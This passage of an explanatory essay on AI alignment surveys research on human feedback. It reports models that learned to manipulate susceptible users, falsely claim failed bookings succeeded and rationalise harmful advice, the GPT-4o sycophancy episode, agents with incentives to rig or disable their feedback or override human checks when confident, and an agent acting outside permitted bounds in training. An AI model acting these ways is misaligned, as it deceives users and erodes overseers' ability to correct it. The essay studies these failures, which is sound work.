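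The drawback is that somebody has to define that hypothetical situation precisely, including what counts as asking and whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues accept that this requires deciding a great deal in advance, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The remedy also excludes some useful feedback, because a customer who had never used the summariser would have no opinion about its particular faults.

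These results describe an agent that plans ahead with full knowledge of how it will learn its reward. A policy that writes one summary at a time for a frozen reward model has little opportunity to plan this way. But feedback can also go wrong without planning, if training reinforces whatever led people to approve.

### Changing what people want

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy works best if there is some fact about what people want that the system can't change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens when the system changes what people want.

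In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the system breaks even after two recommendations and is 800 points ahead after ten. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore convert him. Collecting ratings more often won't help, because every rating is already sincere and up to date.

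Whether one-shot feedback protects Bob depends on when developers record his preferences. If they record and freeze them before he sees any conspiracy theories, the system will not make him a believer. But if they happen to record them after he has become one, the system will keep him one, which is an example of lock-in. Periodic retraining may not help either, because he will keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

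Freezing early preferences can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. One judges everything by how a person feels at the end, much as RLHF raters judge a finished answer, and this gives the system even more reason to persuade that person. Another looks only one step ahead, which removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others. For example, the system can still gain from clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person that could come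 about would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, that rule prevents the system from doing anything. Each of the eight rules either allows harmful influence in some example or prevents too much useful help.

These toy examples show only that each rule can fail. They also assume that the developer knows exactly how people's preferences will change, so real cases should be harder. Banning all influence would be a poor response, since people use tutors and therapists partly to change. A developer can still rule out some methods beforehand. For instance, the summarising company could forbid its system from making news sound more alarming, even if readers came to rate alarming summaries highly.

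### What models learn from a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce such strategies without anyone intending it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with new conversations.

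The experiments used four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted a therapist's approval for a harmful habit, some were considering a harmful act for the first time, and others asked political questions. The rest wanted to book a trip or event, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see that it had.

When harmful replies could win positive feedback from every user, the model learned to give them within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views and left out the dangers of what users were considering. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful during training.

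Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users easy to win over in this way. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful advice, while it treated the others properly. In another version, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for the susceptible users and blue for the others, and the model learned to use it. When the two groups started with identical messages and the model had to use their later replies to tell them apart, it gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

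An average rating would be a poor way to detect a model that gives bad advice only to susceptible users, since most users get good advice and the rest are pleased with the bad advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests.

The safeguards did not reliably work:

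- Williams and colleagues mixed in existing safety data, up to 75% of all training examples. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell, but scores on the standard tests improved, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming false successes and instead asked users whether they really wanted to go. The filter could see the failed booking, and its instructions warned it about hidden errors, but it often missed this subtler tactic.
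- They asked the model to reason privately before answering. Its reasoning almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had not involved any written reasoning. Process-level feedback could therefore reward a persuasive excuse.

These results don't show how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and it is unrealistic to assume that a booking tool always fails or that harmful acts make users happier. Williams and colleagues argue only that the behaviour can emerge if a small minority of people give feedback of this kind. For evidence from real people, they point to a study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters are harder to target than users because the model usually has no information about them and can't tailor its tactics to individuals.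 They lose some of this protection when they chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgment.

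OpenAI's update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

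OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial had again measured approval, so it couldn't show that the model was winning approval for the wrong reasons.

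OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Continuing observation caught the mistake, but only after many people had used the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a passage that Willison quotes in his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

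OpenAI's main remedy was to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on checks. This is a sensible example of setting a rule in advance. User ratings can still inform training, but they no longer outweigh all other evidence.

### Does the flattery come from feedback?

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested more directly, in a live experiment, what happens when a developer gives user reactions more weight. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users would leave a "love" reaction, then randomly assigned real users to three versions of a chatbot. Compared with the baseline, a moderate weight on this reward raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight by 28%. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, so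 a developer looking only at love reactions would have chosen the version with the more obvious fault.

It is less clear to what extent feedback causes sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and notes that this evidence often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about whether models are sycophantic before any feedback training. One study found that they were, but a later check on OpenAI's untuned models did not reproduce the result.

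*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) most directly challenges the view that preference training causes sycophancy. It follows several models through every saved stage of training, using projects that publish the whole process. It concludes that sycophancy arises mainly while a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers, before it is trained on preferences. If so, developers can't avoid sycophancy just by not collecting ratings. This is compatible with Williams and colleagues' findings, since sycophancy that begins early can still grow when users reward it.

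Freezing the feedback would not remove the problem either. *Locating Sycophancy* cites tests of 11 models, which on average protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same research found that existing preference datasets reward this behaviour, so a company that trained a model once on such a dataset would teach it flattery without any live users. The evidence therefore counts against treating approval as the goal, no matter when people give it. Live ratings make the mistake worse because they let the system adapt to each person.

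### Shah's three difficulties

Rohin Shah, whose analogy of the car without sensors supports continuing feedback, raised three difficulties with it himself.

**The system may have an incentive to disable the feedback.** Suppose it keeps an estimate of what people want, updates that estimate as they respond, and always acts on the current version. Judged by the current estimate, any future change to it looks like a mistake, because the system would then pursue something else. Switching off the part that learns may therefore score very well. Armstrong and colleagues' agent has a different incentive, to rig the learning process, because it maximises the reward it will eventually learn rather than its current estimate.

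Shah replies that the goals in such an arrangement come from the person, so the person and the system might pursue a goal together without the system having long-term goals of its own. He also points to uncertainty about the reward, which assistance games build in. For example, suppose an assistant could delete a customer's old files. Deleting them is worth 10 if she wants them gone and −20 if she doesn't. The assistant can act alone, or it can let her check first and stop it. If she stops it, the value is zero.

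| Assistant's confidence that she wants it | Act alone | She checks and never errs | She checks and errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |

If the assistant is 60% confident that its action is good, it does much better by leaving the person in control. At 95% confidence, leaving her in control is better only if she rarely makes mistakes. If she errs one time in ten, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one, the assistant expects a slightly better result from ignoring her. At 99% confidence, an error rate above about 2% is enough to make ignoring her seem better. The system therefore has the least reason to accept feedback when it is most confident, even if it is wrong. Relying on the system's uncertainty also fails, as inverse reward design does, if the system never considers the right goal.

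Uncertainty helps only if the system treats feedback as evidence about something it can't change. Armstrong and colleagues' agent that refused to ask its parents was uncertain too, but it did better by its own measure if it stayed uncertain. In an assistance game, the assistant can't gain by changing the person's goal because that goal is fixed, whereas Bob's goals can change.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested teaching the system that people disapprove of tampering so strongly that no other reward could make up for it. Shah found this promising. It would require giving at least one piece of feedback in advance, and someone would have to make sure that the system's idea of tampering covered the cases that matter.

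**People may be unable to judge.** A very capable system may need feedback on questions that nobody understands. Shah is optimistic because he thinks that if only such hard questions remain, the system has probably learned the simpler things people want, which should be enough to avert the worst outcomes. Better AI tools could also help people judge.

That reply works for questions that are difficult in themselves, but raters can also get simple questions wrong when they lack evidence. The users in the booking experiment could easily have judged whether they had a ticket if they had seen the error message. Tools that reveal such evidence should help, but only if whoever uses them can interpret it. GPT-4o-mini had the evidence and still missed much of the manipulation.

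**People may not know the goal.** People often find out what they want only as they go along. Shah answers that developers can't assume people's feedback will always be adequate, and must also look after the process by which people work out what they want. This leaves open how to do that. At a minimum, a developer could let people revise earlier answers and ask them again when the system isn't there to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues' examples suggest that the developer will still have to decide which changes of mind to respect.

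### Errors before the next correction

Honest and well-informed feedback can still arrive too late. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

In such a situation, distribution shift is much less of a problem. The system may do badly when it meets something new, but developers can retrain it on the new cases before the losses matter. This still requires a good objective, since retraining on flattering ratings would make things worse. A rough estimate of the loss before each correction is

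$$\text{loss} = \text{error rate} \times \text{decisions per interval} \times \text{damage per error}$$

Suppose the summarising company updates its system after every 10,000 summaries, and 1% of them contain an error, which makes 100 errors between updates. If each error wastes ten cents' worth of a reader's time, the company loses $10 before the next correction. If the customers are doctors and each error costs $5,000, it loses $500,000. Updating ten times as often would reduce the loss before each correction to $50,000, if raters could find the errors that quickly.

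Christiano's formal version uses $\rho$ for the largest difference that one decision can make, $k$ for the delay in decisions before new data can affect the system, and $T$ for the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

When $T$ rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, this limit grows tenfold while the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision drops by 90%. Standard proofs of such limits apply to simpler learning problems than training a neural network. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, and says he would reconsider if experiments contradicted it.

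Christiano's definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people. A system that can disable its feedback is therefore in a high-stakes situation, even if each of its ordinary decisions is trivial. But low stakes don't guarantee safety. He describes a world in which every large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Things could still get much worse if people couldn't understand the steps, because they wouldn't know what to correct.

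Online correction does not help when the first error is irreversible. If a system makes errors in 1% of its decisions, the chance of at least one error passes 50% by the 69th decision. If that error deletes the only copy of a patient's record, it makes little difference whether the company planned to retrain the system after 100 decisions or 10,000.

For decisions like these, the company has to act beforehand. It can withhold permission to delete records, require a person to approve each deletion, or keep backups so that some otherwise permanent errors can be reversed. These safeguards also need to apply during training, when the system is still changing and may already have access to real tools. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had acted outside its permitted bounds during a training run.

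## Idealised schemes that take all human input at the start

A rule against deleting patients' records is easy to settle in advance because it covers only one kind of action. Some researchers have proposed schemes that would settle far more. People give input once, and a computation works out from it what an AI system should do from then on. Each scheme needs a substitute for the feedback people would otherwise give later.

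### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

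The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

The system gets information about people's minds, perhaps from complete readouts of their brains rather than a questionnaire. Its programmers supply the procedure for extrapolating from those minds, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. Instead of waiting for people to complain, the system predicts what they would regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

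Predictions about distant versions of people are unreliable, so Yudkowsky at first wanted the system to need much more agreement to act than to refrain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Where the future depends on choices people have not yet made, the system should wait and leave the options open.

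The main protection against programmers' mistakes is that the initial dynamic can replace itself. One of the first things the system works out is which procedure people would want it to use, and the answer might be quite unlike CEV. Yudkowsky realised that his own rules about agreement could get in the way of this. Suppose the initial dynamic changes its rules only if 90% of the extrapolated people agree, and 80% of them want to lower that threshold to 60%. The threshold will stay at 90%, but if the programmers had set it at 75%, the same people would have got their 60% rule. Within two days of writing the rules down, Yudkowsky decided that they belonged in the initial dynamic only if they did not make the dynamic too hard to change.

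### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a system's goal by describing a process that would find it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He said he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

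In this scheme, developers record how a person responds to many inputs and define her as the simplest model that fits the records. They then imagine this model in an environment with enormous resources, where she can deliberate for as long as she needs. Her final decision defines what is good. In the precise version, the process outputs a number that the AI tries to maximise, and she could base that number on how the real world turned out. Any changes she makes to her views while deliberating replace later feedback from real people.

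*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every mathematical model of a human brain will be wrong in some way. Christiano has replied to a similar worry, that minds are too fragile to simulate. He argues that if a slightly faulty model of a person soon makes bad predictions, observations of the real person will quickly rule it out. This is a good answer for situations like those the developers recorded. But the simulated person may deliberate for longer than anyone has lived, in an environment nobody has ever experienced. A model that matched every recorded response could still go wrong there, and the developers would have no observations of the real person in that environment to check it against.

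A critic raised a different problem in an online discussion of the scheme. If the simulated person uses her resources to predict what the AI will do, the AI's choices can affect what she sees and therefore what she writes. The AI might then behave in whatever way would lead her to write a definition that is easy to satisfy. The critic thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another participant replied that the simulated person must not listen to the AI. That would remove the influence, but she might need to study the AI to judge how well it was doing.

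### HCH and iterated amplification

Everyone in HCH's endless tree of assistants is a copy of the same person. Let $H(q, f)$ be the answer she gives to question $q$ when she can put further questions to $f$. Christiano's definition is then

$$\text{HCH}(q) = H(q, \text{HCH})$$

For instance, someone asks whether a doctor can rely on a summary. The person asks one assistant to list the summary's claims, another to compare them with the original article, and a third to look for missing warnings. Each assistant can divide up her task in the same way. If everyone uses three assistants, a tree with ten levels below the first person contains 88,573 people.

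People supply only a way of answering questions with help. They do not have to state any values beforehand, because they can apply their values when a question calls for them. The assistants' answers take the place of later feedback. If an assistant finds a missing warning, the person above her can reconsider the summary without any input from outside the tree.

In iterated amplification, the latest model stands in for the assistants. If $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, developers train the next one so that

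$$A_{n+1}(q) \approx H(q, A_n)$$

Each example needs one person and a few answers from the latest model. If training worked perfectly, the model would imitate a tree with ten levels of assistants after ten rounds.

This procedure restores interaction because, in each round, a real person works with the current model and can notice if it has started to ignore dosage warnings. In the terms used for the summarising company, this is batched feedback, although HCH itself takes all its human input at the start. Developers could lose this advantage by training a model of the person once and using it in her place in every later round.

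Mistakes that the human overseer doesn't notice become part of the next model. Abram Demski has pointed out that amplification therefore depends on every round preserving what Christiano calls corrigibility, which includes caution about whether the system is aligned and whether it is being cautious enough. If a round made the model slightly less cautious, the model would also be worse at helping people detect the change.

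### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, also uses one person's answers, but takes them from imagined alternative versions of the past. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists the use of QACI to implement CEV or the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out its values before making irreversible choices.

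A person receives a file containing a question and, after a fixed interval, such as a week, saves her answer in another file. The question she actually receives hardly matters, because the two files mainly mark where in the world a question went in and an answer came out. The AI's goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a different question.

The different question might explain the situation and ask her what the AI should aim for. A week is too short to answer that, so she could write some notes and ask for them to go into the question file in another imagined version of the same week. If $q_n$ is the question in version $n$, the next question is

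$$q_{n+1} = q_n + \text{the notes she writes in response to } q_n$$

If 5,200 versions of one person each work for a week, together they can do a century's work. Each version can correct the notes the previous one left, so the notes take the place of later feedback.

*formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* (Leake and Persson) formulates the plan mathematically, using probability distributions over states of the world. One difficulty is identifying the question file within a mathematical description of the entire physical world. If the definition picks out a backup copy by mistake, changing that copy will not change what the person reads, and she will spend the week answering the wrong question.

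| Scheme | What people supply | What the system must work out | What replaces later feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Information about everyone's minds and a way to extrapolate from it | What people would agree on if they knew more and had grown up further together | Predicted regret |
| Indirect normativity | Records of one person's responses and a description of an environment | What she would decide after long deliberation | Her second thoughts |
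| HCH | One person's way of answering questions with help | What an endless tree of her copies would answer | Her assistants' answers |
| QACI | A question file and an answer file | What she would have answered to other questions | Notes to herself |

The main input in each case is a procedure for finding values, although people's minds and habits of thought already contain some of the values it will find. Christiano recommends this approach. He argues that developers should use a definition of a human mind, or a description in words, to point to an instruction rather than to specify values directly. The instruction could be to do whatever people want, and to ask them when the time comes.

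### Whether the simulated people know enough

Shah applied his analogy of the car without sensors to schemes like these. He wrote that idealised or simulated people need experiences similar to those of real people to give good feedback. For instance, a simulated customer of the summarising company can account for the switch to medical decisions only if she experiences it or thinks of it.

CEV comes closest to meeting Shah's condition, because it extrapolates how people would grow up together and influence one another. But the system has to predict all of this correctly. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal asked why it should try, since an AI that needs to know what humanity will want in a thousand years could wait that long and ask, and get a better-informed answer.

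Yudkowsky replies to this in his paper. People once accepted slavery, and may now accept practices they will later regard as crimes. A system that only waits would let these practices continue. But he does not want prediction to replace people's choices permanently. As people become wiser, their actual decisions should differ less from their volitions, until a direct vote could replace the predictions.

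The 2012 version of indirect normativity does much worse on Shah's condition. It relies on hypothetical people who are very unlike real people and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. Christiano himself later listed this as a minor weakness. He also doubted that an AI capable of gaining power would necessarily be able to reason about such an abstract definition.

His later version uses people living in the real world under the protection of their AI. A person today chooses someone to decide for her, possibly her future self. That person can pass the decision on again, until it reaches someone able to judge. The AI has to predict what this last person would say about the future she wants.

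A critic replied that the chain might lead to a person in a very unlikely future, which the AI would have had no reason to learn to predict. She would also probably be busy with her own life. The AI could copy her into a virtual room and explain the problem to her, but then her situation would again be unlike anyone's real life. Christiano answered that the chain should lead to people almost indistinguishable from those who will really exist, and that they need only answer questions about their own future.

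He admits that this probably can't work fully. The last person might realise that something in her past was a terrible mistake, but if she said so, the AI would choose a different future and hers would never exist, so she would have a reason to keep quiet. He thinks this problem is even worse for many other ways of defining values. Making the simulated person's life more realistic can also make her answers less honest, because she then has more to lose.

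In HCH, each person exists only long enough to answer a question. In QACI, the century of work consists of the same week repeated 5,200 times. The person could telephone a doctor, but that week's doctor would never have used the finished system. The person may well imagine the dangers of medical summaries, but if she doesn't, none of her other versions will have experienced them either. Iterated amplification has an advantage here, because real people live through the months between rounds.

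### How a single act could arrange for feedback

The best defence of these schemes is that one-shot input need not mean fixed values. A developer who writes down ten principles will lose everything she leaves out. In Yudkowsky's illustration, such a list covers ten of the 245 components of human psychology, and people object whenever the AI disregards one of the other 235. But a procedure that consults whole minds can find drives the developer never thought of. This is a good reply to the argument from incomplete objectives, because that argument applies to a list of attributes that somebody has to write.

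The procedure also allows errors to be corrected as it runs. Suppose that each of QACI's 5,200 steps has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error. Without correction, the chance of finishing with no serious errors left is only about 0.6%. If the next version of the person catches and repairs 99% of these errors, the chance rises to about 95%. Her notes provide feedback during the process, as the car's sensors do, even though real people supplied all their input before it started.

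That calculation assumes that the next version can recognise the error, but all the versions are the same person at the same moment in her life, so they will tend to overlook the same things. If she mistakes confidence for competence in the first week, she will probably do so in the other 5,199 weeks. CEV draws on everybody, so somebody is more likely to object, but it then depends on the rules for combining their views.

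Developers may even be able to leave questions about reasoning to the procedure, such as what it means to choose rationally, the subject of decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano is not convinced that people must settle this question before they build an AI. He thinks studying it might still help people understand how a system's overall behaviour emerges from its parts, but he considers this reason weaker than many assume.

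The defence covers two different kinds of process. In the first, simulated people give one another feedback. This can bring out the consequences of what the developers recorded, but it can't show how real customers have changed since then unless the system gets that information from somewhere else. In the second, the initial specification tells the system to keep asking real people. For instance, the summarising company could specify once that a panel of customers will revise its guidelines every month. Although the designers specify this process only once, the feedback is no longer one-shot, because people keep supplying new information.

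### Why the starting point still matters

The strongest reply is that developers get only one chance to specify the process, whichever one they choose. Yudkowsky says that programmers don't have to get the initial dynamic exactly right, because it can improve itself. But he also says that it must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, including how to improve itself. If it doesn't, the improvements may be no good.

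Yudkowsky's own example is a system that serves each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. Somebody must first decide how to separate people's wishes and how they may affect one another, and no individual's wishes can change those rules, even though the system sounds more respectful of people's freedom than a collective procedure. A collective procedure could later lead to a separate one for each person, but the reverse is impossible. He therefore thinks individual volition could be a good end point but can't be the start.

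The programmers would have to decide how to treat babies. A six-month-old baby's mind may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult, so a system that extrapolated from that mind alone might turn the baby into something quite different. Perhaps a future civilisation would approve, but extrapolating each person separately would settle the matter in advance, while a collective procedure could still consider it.

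Another problem is deciding what makes people wiser. In a discussion of CEV, one participant suggested sending people to a website about rational thinking and then asking them again what they wanted. Another replied that somebody else would send them to church. Yudkowsky's definition includes extrapolating people as they would wish to be extrapolated, but that wish must also come from some version of them, and the programmers choose the first version. He accepts that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each correct by its own standards, and is content with this as long as they all lead to a good world. If one led to a bad world, the people in it could not rely on the final procedure to reveal the problem.

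Yudkowsky considers adding a final check, a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no before the system starts. He worries that this would give people in the past a veto over the future. Someone from the America of 1800 might have been so shocked by the America of 2000 that he would have rejected all of it, including the abolition of slavery. Yudkowsky was undecided whether a safe system would need such a judge.

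The judge is also less reliable if the programmers can keep trying. Suppose she rejects 95% of bad designs, and the programmers revise and resubmit after each rejection. If they submit 20 bad designs and her mistakes are independent, she has a 64% chance of approving at least one. They could easily submit that many, because they only get a yes or no and have to guess what to fix. She could give much better feedback by explaining her objections, but she might then shape the future much more than Yudkowsky intended.

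Interactive systems also need a good starting point. Stuart Armstrong, who led the work on agents that rig their own learning, and Shah have disagreed about how much such a system must know. Shah thinks an AI motivated to help could present people with their options and ask what they prefer, without first learning how to extrapolate their values. Armstrong replies that knowing when to ask already takes a good grasp of what people care about. For example, a robot shouldn't usually ask permission to move six centimetres to the right, but it should if a cat is trapped between it and the wall.

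Shah answered that a person could help an alien without knowing what the alien would want after long reflection. If the person acted very cautiously until they had learned how the alien thinks, they would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted that this would work with a sufficiently strange alien, because the person would keep interpreting its behaviour using human assumptions.

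Shah has the stronger argument where mistakes are reversible and the system really is cautious. Both approaches depend on a starting point that nobody can correct if it fails badly enough. In an interactive system, that starting point needs enough caution and understanding to keep later corrections possible. In a one-shot scheme, it must also contain, or be able to work out, everything those corrections would have added.

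### Definitions and recipes

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's 2012 scheme to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The definition is precise, though nobody can count that far. The hope is that an AI could at least approximate the result of the scheme's simulated deliberation, as it might approximate $n$.

Mathematicians can approximate $n$ as $x / \ln x$, where $x = 2^{2^{100}}$, and can prove that the relative error is about one part in $10^{30}$. Nobody has a comparable proof for methods of predicting the result of a century of human thought. An AI could be badly wrong about what the person would decide, and developers would have no independent way to calculate the answer.

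A scheme can serve as a definition of the right answer or as a recipe for training a system. A definition sets a standard, and developers can use any evidence to estimate what meets it. The summarising company could ask raters every month what its customers would want if they had checked each summary against the original. This combines an idea like Yudkowsky's with online feedback. If the raters find that the standard leaves something out, the company can change it.

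If the same scheme is a recipe, developers collect the input, run the procedure and use the result. The result will lack anything the input leaves out, unless the procedure can recover it. HCH is a definition and iterated amplification is the recipe for it, so a critic who objects that HCH lacks online feedback still has to check whether iterated amplification lacks it too. Christiano also presented his 2012 scheme as a definition. He said that nobody would want to run an AI with the values it laid out, but that its precision made objections easier to state and work on.

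*Approval directed agents*, another of Christiano's proposals, shows how developers could move gradually from a practical system towards an idealised definition. An AI called Arthur takes the actions that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. The definition can give Hugh hypothetical advantages, such as hindsight, powerful computers and plenty of time. In practice, Arthur could begin with a simpler version of Hugh and help him define a better overseer for Arthur's more capable successor. The real Hugh could stay involved and object to a bad definition before anyone built the next system.

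QACI is closer to a recipe, because its formal goal is meant for an AI to pursue. CEV is also partly a recipe. Yudkowsky allows programmers to spend years testing and adjusting the initial dynamic, but they would eventually set it in motion and could then no longer treat it as a draft. Developers can revise a flawed definition of human values while it exists only on paper, but, as Yudkowsky recognised early on, a system that maximises it as a fixed utility function won't let anyone change it.

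## Recursive quantilizers and the dispute over their one-shot feedback

A system that maximises a flawed definition of human values will tend to exploit its errors. One response is to make the system optimise less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed doing this with what she called a quantilizer. Demski's scheme, which Shah criticised for taking all its feedback at once, uses a quantilizer at every stage.

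### How a quantilizer limits risk

A quantilizer needs a base distribution that people believe to be fairly safe. This distribution assigns a probability to each possible action. It might, for example, consist of the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely she is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by a value function, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random. When $q$ is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

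If $\gamma(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. So if the base distribution leads to catastrophe with probability $c$, the quantilizer does so with probability at most $c/q$.

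Suppose a base model writes a fatally misleading medical summary one time in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will do so at most one time in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if every fatal summary scores in the top 1%. If the fatal summaries are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million. The limit holds in either case, so the developer doesn't need to know where the fatal summaries rank.

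The KL penalty protects against rare disasters less well than a quantilizer does, because it restricts only an average. A policy could raise an action's probability from one in a billion under the starting model to 1%, making it ten million times as likely, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could make the action at most 100 times as likely.

Best-of-$n$ has a similar limit, since choosing the best of 100 answers can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. This limits the risk of rare disasters, but ordinary quality can still fall while the score rises. Gao and colleagues found such over-optimisation with best-of-$n$.

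MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes an AI that tries to cure cancer. If its value function counts only cancer cases, it might score well by spreading some other fatal disease. People hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer based on human actions would be unlikely to choose it. Taylor proved that, among strategies with the same limit on risk, quantilizing scores highest on the value function.

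### Where the limit fails

The limit depends on what the value function leaves out, as Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019). If the omissions can only make actions worse than they look, a quantilizer gives the best available guarantee. But if they can also make actions much better than they look, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Suppose 1% of a doctor's actions do a million units of hidden harm, and another 1% do a million units of hidden good. These cancel out on average, so imitating her is safe. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might choose only from the harmful 1%, and would then do a million units of harm every time.

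Choosing from a very small fraction also takes many samples. The obvious method draws about 100 samples to pick from the top 1%, and about a million to pick from the top millionth. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) concludes that developers would probably get more capability from bigger models trained for longer. According to *MONA* (2025), a paper on stopping AI systems from exploiting flaws in their rewards, it is also hard to assess when a quantilizer's results are good enough. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

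The risk adds up when a quantilizer makes many choices. If each of 100 choices has a risk of at most one in 10,000, the combined risk is at most one in 100. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This is a concern for Demski's scheme, which applies quantilization repeatedly.

### Learning how to read feedback

Demski wanted a more elaborate system because people's feedback often can't be taken literally. In *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020), he points out that someone who calls an answer "weird" usually means it is unusual, but sometimes means it is bad. A rater's judgments may also be worse just before lunch. He compares the problem to learning a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, and the grammar rules that adults teach them have exceptions, yet nearly all children learn to speak correctly, and some eventually speak better than their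 teachers.

A developer could write a formula for interpreting feedback, but it would contain errors. If she instead trained a system to learn the interpretation, she would need a formula for judging how well it learns. Each added level of learning helps a little but leaves her with another formula to write. Demski wants a single system that learns at all these levels.

He also wants people to judge the system's reasoning, because some faults don't show in its answers. For instance, a system could predict its rewards very accurately by modelling the button that delivers them. Its developers wanted it to learn what people value, and they might not be able to tell from its predictions that it had learned about the button instead.

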